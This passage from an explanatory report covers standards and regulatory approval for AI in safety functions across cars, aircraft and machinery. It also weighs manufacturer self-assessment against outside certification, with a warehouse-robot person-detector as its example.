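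ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions generally, explains risks and methods but contains no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to meet. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, and the part with application examples also considers how security threats affect safety. ISO/IEC closed the committee-draft vote on that part on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so a buyer should not accept it as a finished benchmark.

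In December 2024, ISO published more specific guidance for carmakers, ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. It connects the standards for equipment faults, such as a broken camera, with those for hazards that arise when equipment works as designed but cannot handle a situation, such as when a working camera's detector misses a person pushing a bicycle. To follow it, developers have to trace safety requirements through the data, the model and the tests to a safety argument for the whole vehicle. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional kind of standard, and following it does not by itself give a car legal approval.

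### Approval for cars and aircraft

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types. A carmaker must first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years. It must then show how it has assessed and treated the risks of the vehicle type, and report on its monitoring at least once a year. ISO/SAE 21434 can help with this work, but the authority's approval covers the vehicle type, not compliance with that standard.

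UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires carmakers to identify the software that matters for approval, protect updates from tampering and determine whether each update affects an approved function. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. In the EU, both regulations have applied to all new vehicles in the covered categories since July 2024. Makers of warehouse robots have no equivalent duty to get an authority's approval for their update process.

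Under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the authority examines the manufacturer's safety management and safety concept, tests the vehicle, and receives reports on its use. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring in service. Both go beyond track tests because a fixed set of them cannot cover everything a machine-learned driving system will encounter.

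Aviation regulators grade AI by its role. At EASA's Level 1, AI gives a person information or advice. At Level 2, it works in a team with a person and may carry out decisions, but the person can intervene. At Level 3, it has much more authority to decide and act, with limited or no human supervision. Regulators require stronger evidence when the AI has more authority or when its failure would be more dangerous, so a system that suggests a fuel-saving route needs less evidence than one that lands an aircraft.

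EASA's proposed AI rules cover the first two levels, and there is no general route yet for Level 3. The July 2026 amendment also changed seven articles of EU aviation law to require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components. The existing aviation authorities remain in charge, and an AI Act assessment does not replace their approval.

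A level describes the AI's role but not whether the pilot has enough time to step in, so an assessor should test this before accepting a lower level.

### Outside checks and self-assessment

European legislators disagreed about how many machine makers should need an outside check. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Machinery Regulation would have required one for every category on its high-risk list. Manufacturers' associations objected to the cost and delay, and the final law still lets manufacturers assess their own machines in categories where they follow suitable harmonised standards.

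Supporters of self-assessment point out that a manufacturer knows its machine better than an outside assessor who sees it for a few weeks. If an outside body takes months to approve each update, a known fault may also stay in a robot for longer. Good standards, legal liability and inspections after sale can discourage careless work without delaying every product. The European Union also lets authorities act against a machine that meets the formal requirements but still presents a risk.

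People who want compulsory outside checks worry that a company under pressure to ship will accept weak evidence. In a prominent example, American regulators delegated many certification tasks for Boeing's 737 MAX to the company's own staff, an arrangement that a congressional investigation criticised after two crashes killed 346 people. With a person-detector, buyers also cannot judge the training data or find rare failures in a short trial.

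Outside certification can fail too. The French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. A certifier that relies on documents and announced visits can miss deliberate fraud. Competition for customers may also discourage certifiers from asking difficult questions, although that is hard to establish from one case.

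In 2016 Thomas Hwang and colleagues examined 309 medical devices approved in the EU, where companies choose a notified body to review their devices. The United States, where a government agency reviews devices, had also approved 206 of them. Of the devices approved first or only in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the study does not prove that the reviewers caused the gap, but it suggests that "third-party assessment" covers checks of very different quality.

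Assessment bodies' competence is a particular problem for learned components. The amended AI Act lists codes for the kinds of AI that a body is qualified to examine, such as image-processing or generative systems. Because machinery now falls under its own law, bodies that assess machines do not appear to need this AI-specific designation. The Commission could require comparable expertise when it adds the AI requirements to the machinery rules.

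A compulsory outside check of the warehouse robot seems most justified if a learned detector replaces the scanner, whether or not the detector's weights change after sale. The assessor should be able to choose new test scenes and inspect how the developers handled failures. A manufacturer could reasonably do its own assessment of a change to the box-sorting software if the change does not affect the independent stop or the other safety functions.
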